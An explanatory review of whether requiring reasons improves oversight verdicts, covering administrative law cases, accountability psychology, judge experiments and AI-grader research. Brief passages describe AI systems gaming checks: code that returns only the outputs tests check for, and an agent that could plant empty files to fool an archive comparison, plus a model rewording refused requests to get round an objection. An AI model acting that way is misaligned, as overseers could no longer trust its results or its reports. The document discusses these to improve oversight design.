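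The extra time came with much longer explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the same department, grew from 849 words to 4,014. In one rule from 1959, the agency responded to public comments by stating that it had considered all relevant matters, without saying what they were or whether there had been any. A 1986 Park Service rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park included nearly 6,000 words on public comments and another 6,000 on the rule's history and justification. Yackee and Yackee suggest that the earlier rules may have been too quick, and that the slower process may have made officials easier to hold to account.

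Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had studied the wrong rules. He thinks the problem affects the hundred or so rules a year with major economic effects, and is hidden in averages over thousands of routine rules. He also objected that they started measuring too late, because agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal. A study of 90 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency found that the stage before the proposal averaged about four years and the stage after it about a year and a half.

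McGarity has since conceded that the process works reasonably well for minor rules, and even for many major ones. The remaining concern is high-stakes rules, where the evidence is mostly individual cases. Pierce himself calls the lack of a systematic study a major gap. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, mentions a study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies. The study found that judicial review did not significantly impede the agencies' policy goals. That weakens the strongest claims about courts, but the study doesn't cover rules that agencies never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

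The requirement to state reasons is also probably not the only cause of the delay. Over the same decades, Congress and successive presidents added cost-benefit analyses, reviews by the White House and studies of the effect on small businesses. Pierce gives an example from the nineteenth century, when exploding steamboats killed many passengers. In 1852 Congress created a board to regulate boilers and required it to state reasons for every action, but gave the courts no power to review what it did. Within five years the board had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80 percent. The comparison is loose, since boilers in the 1850s were a simpler subject than modern chemicals. Still, it suggests that stating a reason can take little time or effort, and that the burden comes from having to defend it against every possible attack in court.

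An annotator's one-sentence note is closer to the steamboat board's reasons than to the 12,000 words about Lafayette Park. AI graders can write such notes for very little money, but somebody would still have to read them, and the cost could rise steeply if every note became grounds for an appeal.

### Checking the answer instead

Sometimes an overseer can skip the explanation because anyone can check the result. A developer can test whether annotators are careful by mixing in comparisons with known answers and counting the mistakes. An annotator who gets 98 out of 100 right is probably doing well, whatever reasons they would have given.

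Developers use the same idea to train models on mathematics and programming, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail. Training uses these scores in place of a reward model's. The scores don't show which step was wrong or why another approach would have been better.

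In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published results from R1-Zero, a model it trained without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent during training. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps, although no overseer had told it to. DeepSeek chose simple automatic checks over a learned reward model partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

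This is the best evidence for bare verdicts in AI, because it shows that a model can learn a complicated skill from a long series of passes and fails. But the model learns nothing from a group of equal scores, so the method works only if the model solves a problem at least some of the time. A model can also pass for the wrong reason, as when two errors in a solution cancel out or a program just returns the outputs that the tests check for.

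The people who build the checks also have to do a lot of reasoning beforehand. They have to decide which tests a program must pass, and whether it matters if the code is slow, insecure or impossible for others to maintain. If they leave security out, the model can earn full marks for insecure code. People mostly agree in advance on what counts as a correct sum or sorting program, but not on whether to tell a tired, distracted user to get some sleep or to see a doctor at once. A program can't mark those answers until somebody has decided what a good one should do.

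## The case for requiring reasons only under set conditions

People who would require reasons only under set conditions think that having to give reasons can make an overseer more careful, but can also have no effect or make the overseer defend a bad verdict harder. The effect depends largely on when the overseer writes the reason and who will read it. Psychologists and American courts worked out most of the conditions while studying people and government agencies, so applying them to AI oversight relies largely on analogy.

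### Before or after making up your mind

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify your views to somebody else. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on how it affects judgment and asked when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. A 1989 experiment shows how the same demand for justification can have opposite effects.

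In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants anonymity. They told the rest that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were consistently liberal, consistently conservative or unknown. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and the other half did so afterwards.

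Trained scorers then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while someone who felt that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
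| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a position, and couldn't guess what the other person thought, tried to anticipate objections, while those who had already marked a position collected arguments for it. This simpler thinking appeared when people had taken a position and also expected to defend it. Commitment alone didn't cause it, because the anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they wrote them before or after marking a position.

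Participants who knew their audience's views had the easier option of agreeing with them. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant more liberal opinions, people who wrote their thoughts first averaged about 5.5 when they expected a liberal audience, 4.4 when they expected a conservative one and 4.8 when they were anonymous.

These differences are modest, and complex thoughts can still be wrong. Some of Tetlock's earlier experiments came closer to measuring accuracy. In them, people who expected to justify themselves were less attached to their first impressions and less overconfident when they predicted other people's behaviour. Tetlock also specified that people should learn they will be accountable before they see the evidence.

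In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people respect their audience, don't know its views, and don't feel pressed to defend what they said or did before.

A typical annotation form would probably fail this test, because annotators give their reasons after picking the better answer, when they have already taken a position. It would be better to ask for comments on both answers before the choice. The condition about unknown views is harder to meet, because annotators can tell from the developer's guidelines what the developer wants to hear. If the guidelines emphasize medical risks, for example, it is easy to write "unsafe" about any answer that mentions a dose. Hiding the guidelines would make the labels inconsistent, but the developer can at least keep annotators from knowing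 what the reviewer thinks of a particular answer.

### Judging the method or the result

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish between answering for how you decided and answering for how things turned out. A doctor under process accountability has to show that she ordered sensible tests, while one under outcome accountability has to show that the patient got better.

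Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. It made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project and made their probability estimates more realistic. One explanation is that demanding accuracy does not help people be accurate, and may make them anxious enough to think rigidly. But the advantage depends on the task. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues review, outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that called for an overall impression. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen suggest that process accountability may help only when people have to weigh and combine all the information.

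Patil and colleagues also found a problem with the laboratory studies. Experimenters usually didn't tell people in the process groups what counted as a good procedure, so those people had to think of a method they could defend to anyone. Employees generally know which procedures their managers approve of, and can follow them without thinking, even when the procedures are bad. *Do the Right Thing* reports a related result from a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, where accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

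A developer can judge annotators by whether their answers are correct when it knows the right answers, as it does for the test comparisons it mixes into their work. There may be no agreed right answer for a reply to a grieving user, so the developer has to examine how the annotator decided. A reviewer should check whether the stated reason fits the reply, since an annotator can copy approved phrases from the guidelines without reading the reply.

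A more recent test suggests that the form of the question matters too. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) ran survey experiments on a nationally representative sample, comparing giving reasons with doing a simple numerical cost-benefit analysis. Giving reasons had almost no effect on people's tendency to favour policies from their own party, whereas cost-benefit analysis reduced it. Giving reasons seemed to work somewhat better against a different bias, paying too little attention to the size of a policy's effects.

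Chen and Libgober propose that a procedure corrects a bias only if it disrupts the thinking behind that bias. A loyal party member can easily think of a reason for the party's policy, just as an annotator drawn to a confident answer can type "more accurate". If annotators had to list the factual claims they checked, they would find it harder to fill in the box without checking any. Chen and Libgober's participants were ordinary citizens using simplified procedures, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to trained overseers.

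### Holding overseers to their first reasons

Courts add the condition that an agency cannot later defend a decision with new reasons. Lawyers call this the Chenery rule, after the U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

The company's managers had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize it. The Commission approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but required the managers to give up these shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. It conceded that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. The reason it gave was that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

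The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule. Before the Court, the Commission argued instead that its experience with reorganizations justified strictness because managers control the timing. The Court accepted that the Commission might have adopted a rule on that basis, but the Commission hadn't done so when it acted, so the order could not stand. Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that the Court could require the Commission "to use more words" but that more words would hardly make its purpose clearer.

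Later events gave Black some support. The Commission took no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945, as the appeals court recounted in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. The appeals court overturned the order again, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1947. About six years after the original order, the managers faced the same outcome. Opponents of requiring reasons can fairly call this a waste, though supporters can reply that the Commission finally had to defend the policy as its own after first attributing it to the courts.

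The rule doesn't cover every decision. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that an appeals court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reasons. In Chenery, the Supreme Court distinguished agency decisions because an appeals court can work out the correct legal ground itself but can't make a policy judgment that Congress left to an agency.

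AI oversight could use the same distinction. If a grader fails a wrong sum and gives a bad reason, a reviewer can check the sum and let the fail stand. But if a grader marks down a condolence message because it is "too blunt", and the reviewer finds nothing blunt in it, the reviewer can't uphold the mark by supplying a better objection. The developer asked for the grader's judgment, so the grader should judge the message again.

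The Court applied the Chenery rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a program that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the program because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum in June 2018 that kept Duke's decision and added reasons. Nielsen argued, among other things, that even doubts about the program's legality justified ending it and that it was important to send a message that the government would enforce immigration law.

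The Court refused to consider the added reasons. The department could have explained Duke's original reason more fully or made a new decision for new reasons, but Nielsen had left the old decision in place. The government objected that a fresh decision would be "an idle and useless formality". The Court answered that people need to know an agency's grounds in time to respond to them, that late reasons may be merely convenient in litigation, and that they force everyone to "chase a moving target". Because "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", it did not matter that the head of the department had written the memorandum herself.

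Duke's own reason was not enough. The legal objection was to work permits and other benefits, but Duke had not considered withdrawing only those and still protecting people from deportation. She had also ignored the people who had planned their studies, jobs and families around the program. Everyone agreed that the department could end DACA if it did so properly.

A developer could adopt this rule with little effort by saving each reason with a time stamp when the overseer gives the verdict. The overseer could later explain the reason in more detail or issue a new verdict, but could not change the reason recorded for the old one. This is especially useful with AI graders, because a language model can write a plausible defence of almost any verdict in seconds. A time stamp can't show that the reason influenced the verdict, though, since an overseer can record a pretext when giving the verdict.

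### Reasons that only an auditor reads

An overseer may have good grounds for keeping a reason from the model, since a model that learns exactly why it was refused might rewrite its next request to get around the objection. The developer could instead save the reasons in a log that only auditors read. Deeks studied a similar arrangement in the US government, where officials often justify classified decisions only to one another.

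Deeks argues that secret reasons can still improve decisions. Offices with other expertise may criticize the draft, and the commitment that Schauer described still holds among the colleagues who read it. Deeks imagines that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, has complete freedom to release wartime detainees and gives secret reasons for releasing one of them. If the chairman reversed that reasoning in the next similar case, people in several departments would object, or at least ask for an explanation.

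Secret records may also become public. Deeks describes a former CIA lawyer who applied "the Washington Post test" by considering how Americans would see a program if it leaked. An Obama-era executive order automatically declassifies most classified records after 25 years.

Deeks considers secret reasons a weaker check than public ones, but better than none. Their readers may be too few or too alike to object. For several years, officials relied on secret Justice Department memos that approved harsh interrogation methods. Some reasons give almost no information, as when an official justifies classifying a document by citing "section 1.4(b)". Secret reasons can also give the public false comfort, because people hear that officials deliberated carefully but cannot check whether they did.

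An auditors' log would need to avoid the same weaknesses. A drop-down menu with "policy violation" on it would produce the equivalent of "section 1.4(b)". Auditors who work for the overseer's manager may be reluctant to object. Auditors should choose records at random, because an overseer who can predict which ones they will read needs to be careful only with those. AI graders have no reputation to protect, so auditors would also need the power to have a bad one retrained or replaced.

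### A constructed record of a refusal

In the following invented record, an AI agent is tidying a research group's shared drive, and any deletion needs an overseer's approval. The form doesn't accept a verdict until the overseer has filled in the fields above it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request, 14:02 | Delete 312 survey files, because the archive has copies |
| Rule applied | No deletion without a verified second copy |
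| Evidence relied on | Comparison of file contents at 14:05: 297 files match archive copies and 15 have no match |
| What would change the verdict | Matching copies of the 15 files, or the survey team's confirmation that it doesn't need them |
| Verdict, 14:09 | Deny |
| Second reviewer's check, 14:40 | Read the request, rule and evidence before seeing the verdict. Would allow 297 deletions and refuse 15 |

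The second reviewer has caught the mistake Duke made with DACA, which was rejecting all of something because of an objection to one part. The overseer issues a new verdict that allows the 297 deletions, and the first verdict stays in the log. If the overseer now remembers that a privacy rule also protects some of the files, that reason can support another new verdict but can't be added to the old one.

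The rule field guards against inconsistency because it lets an auditor look up other deletions under the same rule. The rule's name alone would explain very little, as supporters of full reasons would say, but the evidence field shows how the rule applied to these files and lets the reviewer repeat the comparison. Supporters of bare verdicts would answer that a program could make the comparison and block the 15 files without involving anybody. They have a good point for this request, which needs a person mainly when the archive is incomplete or somebody has to decide whether the files still matter.

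The field about what would change the verdict is meant to counter the defensive thinking in the 1989 experiment by making the overseer describe a situation in which "deny" would be wrong before entering that verdict. The form can't prevent the overseer from deciding privately as soon as the request arrives. Opponents would add that a badly behaved agent could learn from this field what to fake. It might put 15 empty files with the right names in the archive, although a comparison of contents would expose them. If the agent and its user can't see the field in the log, supporters of full reasons can object that the user, who might know where the missing copies are, never learns that anyone needs them.

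The second reviewer guards against an overseer who fills in the form mechanically. The reviewer reads the evidence before the verdict to avoid starting from the overseer's conclusion. But this takes a second person's time, and a reviewer from the same team may miss the same problems as the overseer.

Few developers could keep such a record for every verdict, so someone must choose which verdicts need one. Overseers shouldn't make that choice case by case, since they could avoid scrutiny by labeling a difficult decision as routine, much as some of the judges Wald described avoided it by leaving decisions unpublished. A fixed trigger, such as any action the agent can't undo, would make this harder.

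## Does having to give reasons improve the verdict?

Wald thought that writing opinions improved judges' decisions, while the legal realists thought that opinions mostly defended decisions judges had already made. Researchers can test this by giving people the same case, asking only some of them for reasons, and comparing the verdicts. When the question has a right answer, they can judge the verdicts by counting mistakes. More often, they change a detail that should make no difference, such as which party proposed a policy, and measure how much the verdict changes. When officials make real decisions, researchers can check whether the officials followed the law.

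### Writing before deciding

*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) tested working judges from the Chinese province of Zhejiang, who decided invented cases online while attending a training class. In one case, a poor man was rushing his wife, who was about to give birth, to hospital on a motorcycle when he hit another man. The injured man spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the driver could easily repay. Chinese law required the driver to pay in full, but judges who sympathised with him might want to award less.

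Every judge gave both a verdict and written reasons, and only the order varied. Among the judges who decided first, 14 of 44 (32 percent) made the driver pay in full, compared with 24 of 37 (65 percent) among those who wrote their reasons first. The average award was about 138,000 yuan in the first group and about 183,000 in the second. If the order made no difference, a gap in verdicts this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand.

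The judges who wrote first were also less confident, averaging 56 percent against 69 percent for those who decided first. Liu suggests that judges who had already decided used the writing to convince themselves, much as people in the 1989 accountability experiment collected arguments for positions they had already marked. If so, an annotation form that asks for a reason after the choice might make annotators more certain without making them more accurate.

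It is less clear that the judges who wrote first decided better. Liu counts full payment as the better verdict because the law required it, but also calls the case close. Someone who thinks a court should spare a poor man in an emergency could take the same results as evidence that writing makes judges more rigid. Similarly, suppose a developer's guidelines require graders to mark down any answer that gives a drug dose, and a nurse asks the AI system to check a calculation. A grader who has to write reasons first may be more likely to apply the guideline, even though it fits the nurse's request badly.

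Katz and Zamir designed four experiments around cases like this, in which following the rule seems unfair. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result afterwards. They tested whether having to give reasons changes people's willingness to depart from the rule, and whether departing from it in one hard case leads people to do so in later easy ones. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, later compared people with AI models and reported that requiring reasons had little effect on the models, in contrast to people. But when people disagree about whether the rule or fairness should take priority, a change in their verdicts is not necessarily an improvement.

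Liu also changed judges' verdicts without asking for different reasons. In another case, kidnappers forced a businessman to kill an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. When Liu put the legal arguments into more technical language, without adding information, convictions fell from 27 of 39 judges to 19 of 43. In the case about a mistress, judges who first answered an unrelated question about a legal definition also decided somewhat differently, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps part of the benefit of writing an opinion comes from being reminded that you are acting as a judge.

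The interpretation of these results also depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a careful verdict. Liu expected careful judges to be stricter with the motorcyclist and more lenient with the businessman, because he had saved two people by killing one. The law on the businessman's case was unsettled, so a judge who convicted him had not clearly made a mistake.

In a last experiment, Liu tested publicity by telling some judges that law students would discuss their anonymized decisions and reasoning. This had no detectable effect. Only 52 judges finished the experiment, and anonymity left them with little reputation to protect, so the result is weak evidence about reasons published under a judge's name.

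### A bribe that should not have mattered

Liu's second set of experiments had a better measure of error. It used a new group of 145 judges and a case in which three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them to get her money back and hits the motorcycle, and one of the men dies. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter.

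Half of the judges also read that the woman was a government official, that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery. The bribery had no bearing on whether she had defended herself lawfully, so any effect on the sentence was a mistake. Some judges decided at once, some wrote reasons first, and the rest had to wait one minute before entering a decision. The table gives the average sentence in years.

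| Before deciding, judges | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing further | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The bribe added 1.30 years to the sentence when judges decided at once, but only 0.34 years, about four months, when they wrote reasons first. The evidence that writing made the difference is weaker than it looks. The bribe's effect was statistically significant only among judges who decided at once, but this doesn't establish that the two effects differ. In the dissertation, the direct comparison between them was significant only at the 10 percent level. The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), reports that judges who wrote first were "significantly less affected".

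The guilty verdicts are less encouraging. Among judges who decided at once, the bribe raised the conviction rate from 56 to 71 percent. Among those who wrote, the rate was 60 percent without the bribe and 57 percent with it. But among those who waited, the gap was 14 points, about the same as among those who decided at once. None of these differences was statistically significant, since each group had only around 25 judges.

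Another case tested whether writing made judges ignore any detail that might raise a sentence. The judges sentenced a man who had stolen from his co-workers after his employer delayed his wages for three months. Half of the judges were told he had recently served a prison term for theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added about a year to his sentence whether the judges decided at once, wrote or waited. So writing seems to have reduced the bribe's influence but not the influence of a fact the judges were supposed to consider.

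The one-minute wait matters most for AI oversight. If a pause reduces bias as much as writing does, the improvement comes from extra thought, and a developer could delete the written reasons without making the verdicts worse. The judges' timings fit this explanation. In the robbery case, they took 206 seconds on average when they decided at once, 284 when they had to wait and 322 when they had to write. Both slower groups were also less confident. Liu also reports in the published article that delegating the writing to somebody else reinforced the bias, as we would expect if the judge's own thinking reduces it.

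But only 41 judges had to wait, far too few to show that a pause works as well as writing. They were also professionals who knew that a researcher was studying their decisions. An annotator who earns a few cents per comparison could spend a required minute looking at a phone. Requiring a sentence at least makes the annotator write something about the answer, though the annotator might write "more accurate" every time.

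### Biases that survive an explanation

Chen and Libgober's survey experiments included many more people. In them, cost-benefit analysis weakened party loyalty, but giving reasons hardly did. The experiments also covered two other biases. One was framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described in terms of lives saved or deaths. The other was insensitivity to scale, in which support for a crop insurance program stays about the same whether it creates 500 jobs or 2,500.

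| What changed | Effect without the procedure | Change when people gave reasons | Change when people did a cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party backing a highway bill | 29.7 points | Almost none | −10.9 points |
| Lives saved or deaths | 28.3 points | −4.4 points | −9.5 points |
| 500 or 2,500 jobs | 0.2 points | +10.1 points | +5.3 points |

An increase in the last row is an improvement, because people ought to care whether a program creates five times as many jobs. Giving reasons produced the largest increase there, though the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The 4.4-point reduction in the framing effect could easily be due to chance. Combining reasons with the cost-benefit analysis helped more, roughly halving the framing effect.

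Writing an explanation before choosing isn't enough to improve the verdict. Chen and Libgober used that order, which worked well in Liu's motorcycle case, but it had no effect in the experiment on party loyalty. Almost 4,700 people took part, so the sample was unlikely to be too small to show one.

In the cost-benefit analysis, people said what saving half an hour of travel was worth to them, multiplied that figure by the number of trips, and subtracted the cost. Many got the arithmetic wrong, but the exercise still seemed to make them less partisan. Chen and Libgober suggest that thinking about quantities made people focus on being accurate. If the same holds for annotators, asking them to count the factual errors in two answers might help even when they miscount.

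In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested another way to make one-sided explanations harder to write. They sent a questionnaire to every professional judge in Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, members of the public who help decide cases. It described an assault trial in which a witness had recently served two years in prison for illegally possessing and trafficking weapons. The judges had to say how much this counted against the witness's credibility. Before answering, some had to give reasons why the conviction would matter and reasons why it wouldn't.

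| Judges | Reasons on both sides | Conviction not relevant | Somewhat relevant | Clearly or strongly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Not requested | 108 of 143 | 28 | 7 |
| Professional | Requested | 76 of 96 | 20 | 0 |
| Lay | Not requested | 126 of 201 | 60 | 15 |
| Lay | Requested | 105 of 171 | 52 | 13 |

Seven of the professional judges who gave no reasons treated the conviction as clearly or strongly relevant, and none of those who gave reasons did. Otherwise the two groups' answers were much the same. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87 percent probability that giving reasons made professional judges treat the conviction as less relevant, which they call weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38 percent, so giving reasons more likely than not made them treat it as slightly more relevant.

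The experiment had little chance of showing a large benefit, because about three-quarters of the professional judges already thought the conviction irrelevant. It also had no agreed right answer. The researchers counted the lower rating as less biased, but a judge might reasonably learn something about a witness from a conviction for arms trafficking. Of the professional judges who replied, 143 had the short questionnaire and only 96 had the one asking for reasons. If the busiest or least careful judges threw the longer questionnaire away, those who completed it would look better even if giving reasons did nothing.

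Telling people what to look at may work better than asking them to explain. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz asked 300 members of the public and 339 legal practitioners to interpret ambiguous rules. One question was whether leaving containers of drinking water outdoors is littering. In one version the water was for hikers and in the other for drug smugglers, a difference that has nothing to do with the meaning of "littering". Sympathy swayed the practitioners in two of four such cases and the public in all four.

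Participants wrote reasons for their answers, but how they were told to interpret the rule still affected how much sympathy swayed them. Those told to focus on its plain meaning were swayed less than those told to consider what its drafter intended or what policy would be sensible. Katz gave participants no evidence about the drafter's intentions or the best policy, so they had to guess. An overseer who has to guess what a developer would want may be in a similar position.

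Katz also mentions an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided an ordinary car accident case and showed no sympathy bias. In such routine cases, a requirement to give reasons may have little to correct.

### What officials did to avoid explaining

In laboratory experiments, participants can't avoid giving reasons if the researcher demands them, but real officials can sometimes avoid it by making a different decision. Stiglitz studied a change in American government contracting that gave officials this choice.

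The US government reserves some contracts for small businesses whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. Officials could award these without competition and without explaining why. Congress became concerned about the program's growth and possible corruption. From March 2011, an official who wanted to award a contract worth more than $20 million without competition had to justify it in writing, get another official's approval and publish the justification. The rules on when contracts needed competition did not change, so Stiglitz could study the effect of having to explain.

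Stiglitz compared large and smaller contracts before and after the change, which left officials free to award the smaller ones without explanation. The 2021 draft of the study covers about 2,500 new contracts from 2007 to 2015. It estimates that the requirement raised the share of large contracts open to competition by 24 to 37 percentage points, depending on which other factors it controls for. The version published in 2025 keeps this comparison and finds a substantial increase.

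The draft also gives a larger estimate, about 50 points, from comparing contracts just below and just above $20 million. That comparison assumes the contracts are alike except for the requirement to give reasons. The estimate isn't reliable, because the published article found that sophisticated parties were sorting contracts around the threshold. The draft had found no significant sign that officials moved contracts below it after the reform.

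Suppose ten contracts fall slightly below the line and ten slightly above it, and officials open six in each group to competition. To avoid the paperwork, they then cut the price of three contracts above the line that were not opened to competition to $19.9 million. Now 6 of the 13 contracts below the line have competition (46 percent), as do 6 of the 7 above it (86 percent). The comparison appears to show a 40-point benefit, although officials have not opened any more contracts to competition.

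The comparison of large and small contracts is less exposed to this problem. When the draft left out contracts within $1 million of the threshold, the estimates barely changed. But the number of large contracts fell by a little over half relative to the number of small ones. If officials mostly gave up large contracts they would have awarded without competition, the competitive share would rise even if they treated the remaining contracts as before. The reform may still have discouraged favouritism, but we can't assume officials reconsidered each contract and reached a better decision.

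The requirement also changed which businesses won contracts. Firms owned by Native American tribes became less likely to receive one, while firms around Washington, D.C., became more likely. Stiglitz suggests that Washington firms may have better access to lawyers and others skilled in such procedures. Officials could still legally award contracts to tribal firms without competition, provided they justified the large ones. Some officials may have avoided these lawful awards because explaining them was too much trouble.

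This is the best evidence that requiring reasons can change real decisions, but it doesn't separate the effect of writing a justification from the effects of getting somebody's approval and publishing the result. The effect might be much smaller for a note that nobody reads.

The requirement was also one-sided, because officials had to explain only if they avoided competition. AI developers could easily do the same by accident. Suppose an overseer can allow an agent's action with one click but has to write a paragraph to deny it. Near the end of a long shift, the overseer will probably allow more actions, including some that should be denied. If the developer instead requires a paragraph to allow an action, the overseer will probably deny too many. A developer who wants reasons to improve judgment, not just discourage one verdict, should make both verdicts take about the same effort.

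### Jams, posters and advertisements

Explaining can also make judgments worse. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Some students just rated the jams, while others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The first group's ratings agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The second group's average correlation was 0.11.

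Wilson and Schooler thought that people notice the features that are easiest to put into words and then give them too much weight. A student may find it easy to write that a jam is lumpy but hard to say what is good about its flavour. After writing "lumpy", the student marks the jam down for lumps that hardly mattered when they were eating it.

Students don't have to share experts' tastes, so the jam experiment alone doesn't show that they chose badly. In 1993 Wilson and other colleagues avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home and later asking how satisfied they were with it. Students who explained what they liked and disliked about the posters before choosing tended to pick different ones from students who hadn't, and were less satisfied a few weeks later.

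In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found the same pattern in a different task, where participants who gave reasons did worse at judging how much other people would like a set of advertisements. But participants who gave reasons did better at estimating facts, such as the length of the Amazon River. People can work towards a fact from other things they know, but they may not be able to say why they like or dislike an advertisement.

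Liu mentions this research but considers it largely irrelevant to judges, whose work is usually analytical. AI overseers do both kinds of work. An annotator who checks a tax calculation should probably explain it. One who compares two jokes, or two messages to a grieving friend, may be better off choosing first. If the annotator has to write a reason before choosing, "gives more practical advice" comes to mind easily, whereas it is hard to explain why the shorter message sounds kinder. Annotators could then favour messages with advice that a grieving person doesn't want.

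Asking annotators for a reason only after they choose would keep the request from affecting their choice, but they might then make up a reason just to fill in the box. For matters of taste, a developer may have to choose between the better verdict and the more useful explanation, or ask different annotators for each.

### Annotators who quote their evidence

In 2016 Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Some workers gave only a rating. Others also had to give a rationale by copying a short passage from the page that supported their rating. Across about 10,000 judgments, the ratings with passages were more reliable, and experienced workers took almost no longer to give them.

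This suggests that giving a reason can take much less time than the extra 40 seconds annotators needed to write a sentence in the earlier example. An annotator who has read the page already knows roughly where the evidence is and can copy it quickly. The requirement mainly slows down annotators who haven't read the page, which is presumably why it improves the ratings. But annotators can't support every verdict this way, because when an answer's fault is a missing warning rather than a false sentence, there is no passage to quote.

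Ryan Drapeau and colleagues went further in 2016 by having workers argue with each other. On a difficult language task, some workers justified their answers, and others reconsidered theirs after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This raised individual workers' accuracy by 20 percent. People found mistakes more easily when somebody else made the argument, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict.

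Both tasks had answers that researchers could check fairly well. If workers instead had to choose between two reasonable pieces of advice, such as telling a tired user to sleep or to see a doctor, having to give reasons might still make them argue more carefully, but nobody could calculate how much their accuracy had improved.

### AI graders that write first

An AI grader's written explanation can affect its verdict only if the explanation comes first, because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on what came before. The two orders are harder to compare in newer models, many of which reason at length before they begin the visible answer.

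In 2023, Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to mathematics questions. With the standard instructions, which already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 20 when told to solve the problem itself before grading, and in 3 of 20 when also given a correct solution to compare against.

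GPT-4 could often solve these problems on its own, but reading a wrong answer led it into the same mistake. Asking it to explain its comparison did little to prevent this. It improved when it had to do separate work whose result could contradict the answer it had read. Similarly, Chen and Libgober's participants became less partisan when they had to calculate something, but not when they only had to explain themselves. Twenty trials are a small sample and GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact numbers matter less than this pattern.

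Developers can also train a grader to write a critique of an answer before scoring it. In 2024 Zachary Ankner, Mansheej Paul and colleagues trained reward models this way. On a standard set of comparisons, these models picked the better answer more often than ordinary reward models did, by about 5 percentage points for a smaller model and 6 for a larger one. Writing the critique lets the model work through the answer first, which an ordinary reward model can't do because it has to produce its score immediately.

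Writing out reasons first doesn't always help, however. When a grader gives a score directly, it assigns a probability to every possible score, which might be 40 percent for a 7, 35 percent for an 8 and the rest for other scores. Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found in 2025 that averaging over these probabilities gives better judgments than taking only the most likely score, because the average preserves the grader's uncertainty. They also found that writing out reasoning first can concentrate nearly all the probability on one score, which often made the judgments worse. If nearly all of it moves to the 7, the average may no longer reflect that an 8 was almost as likely.

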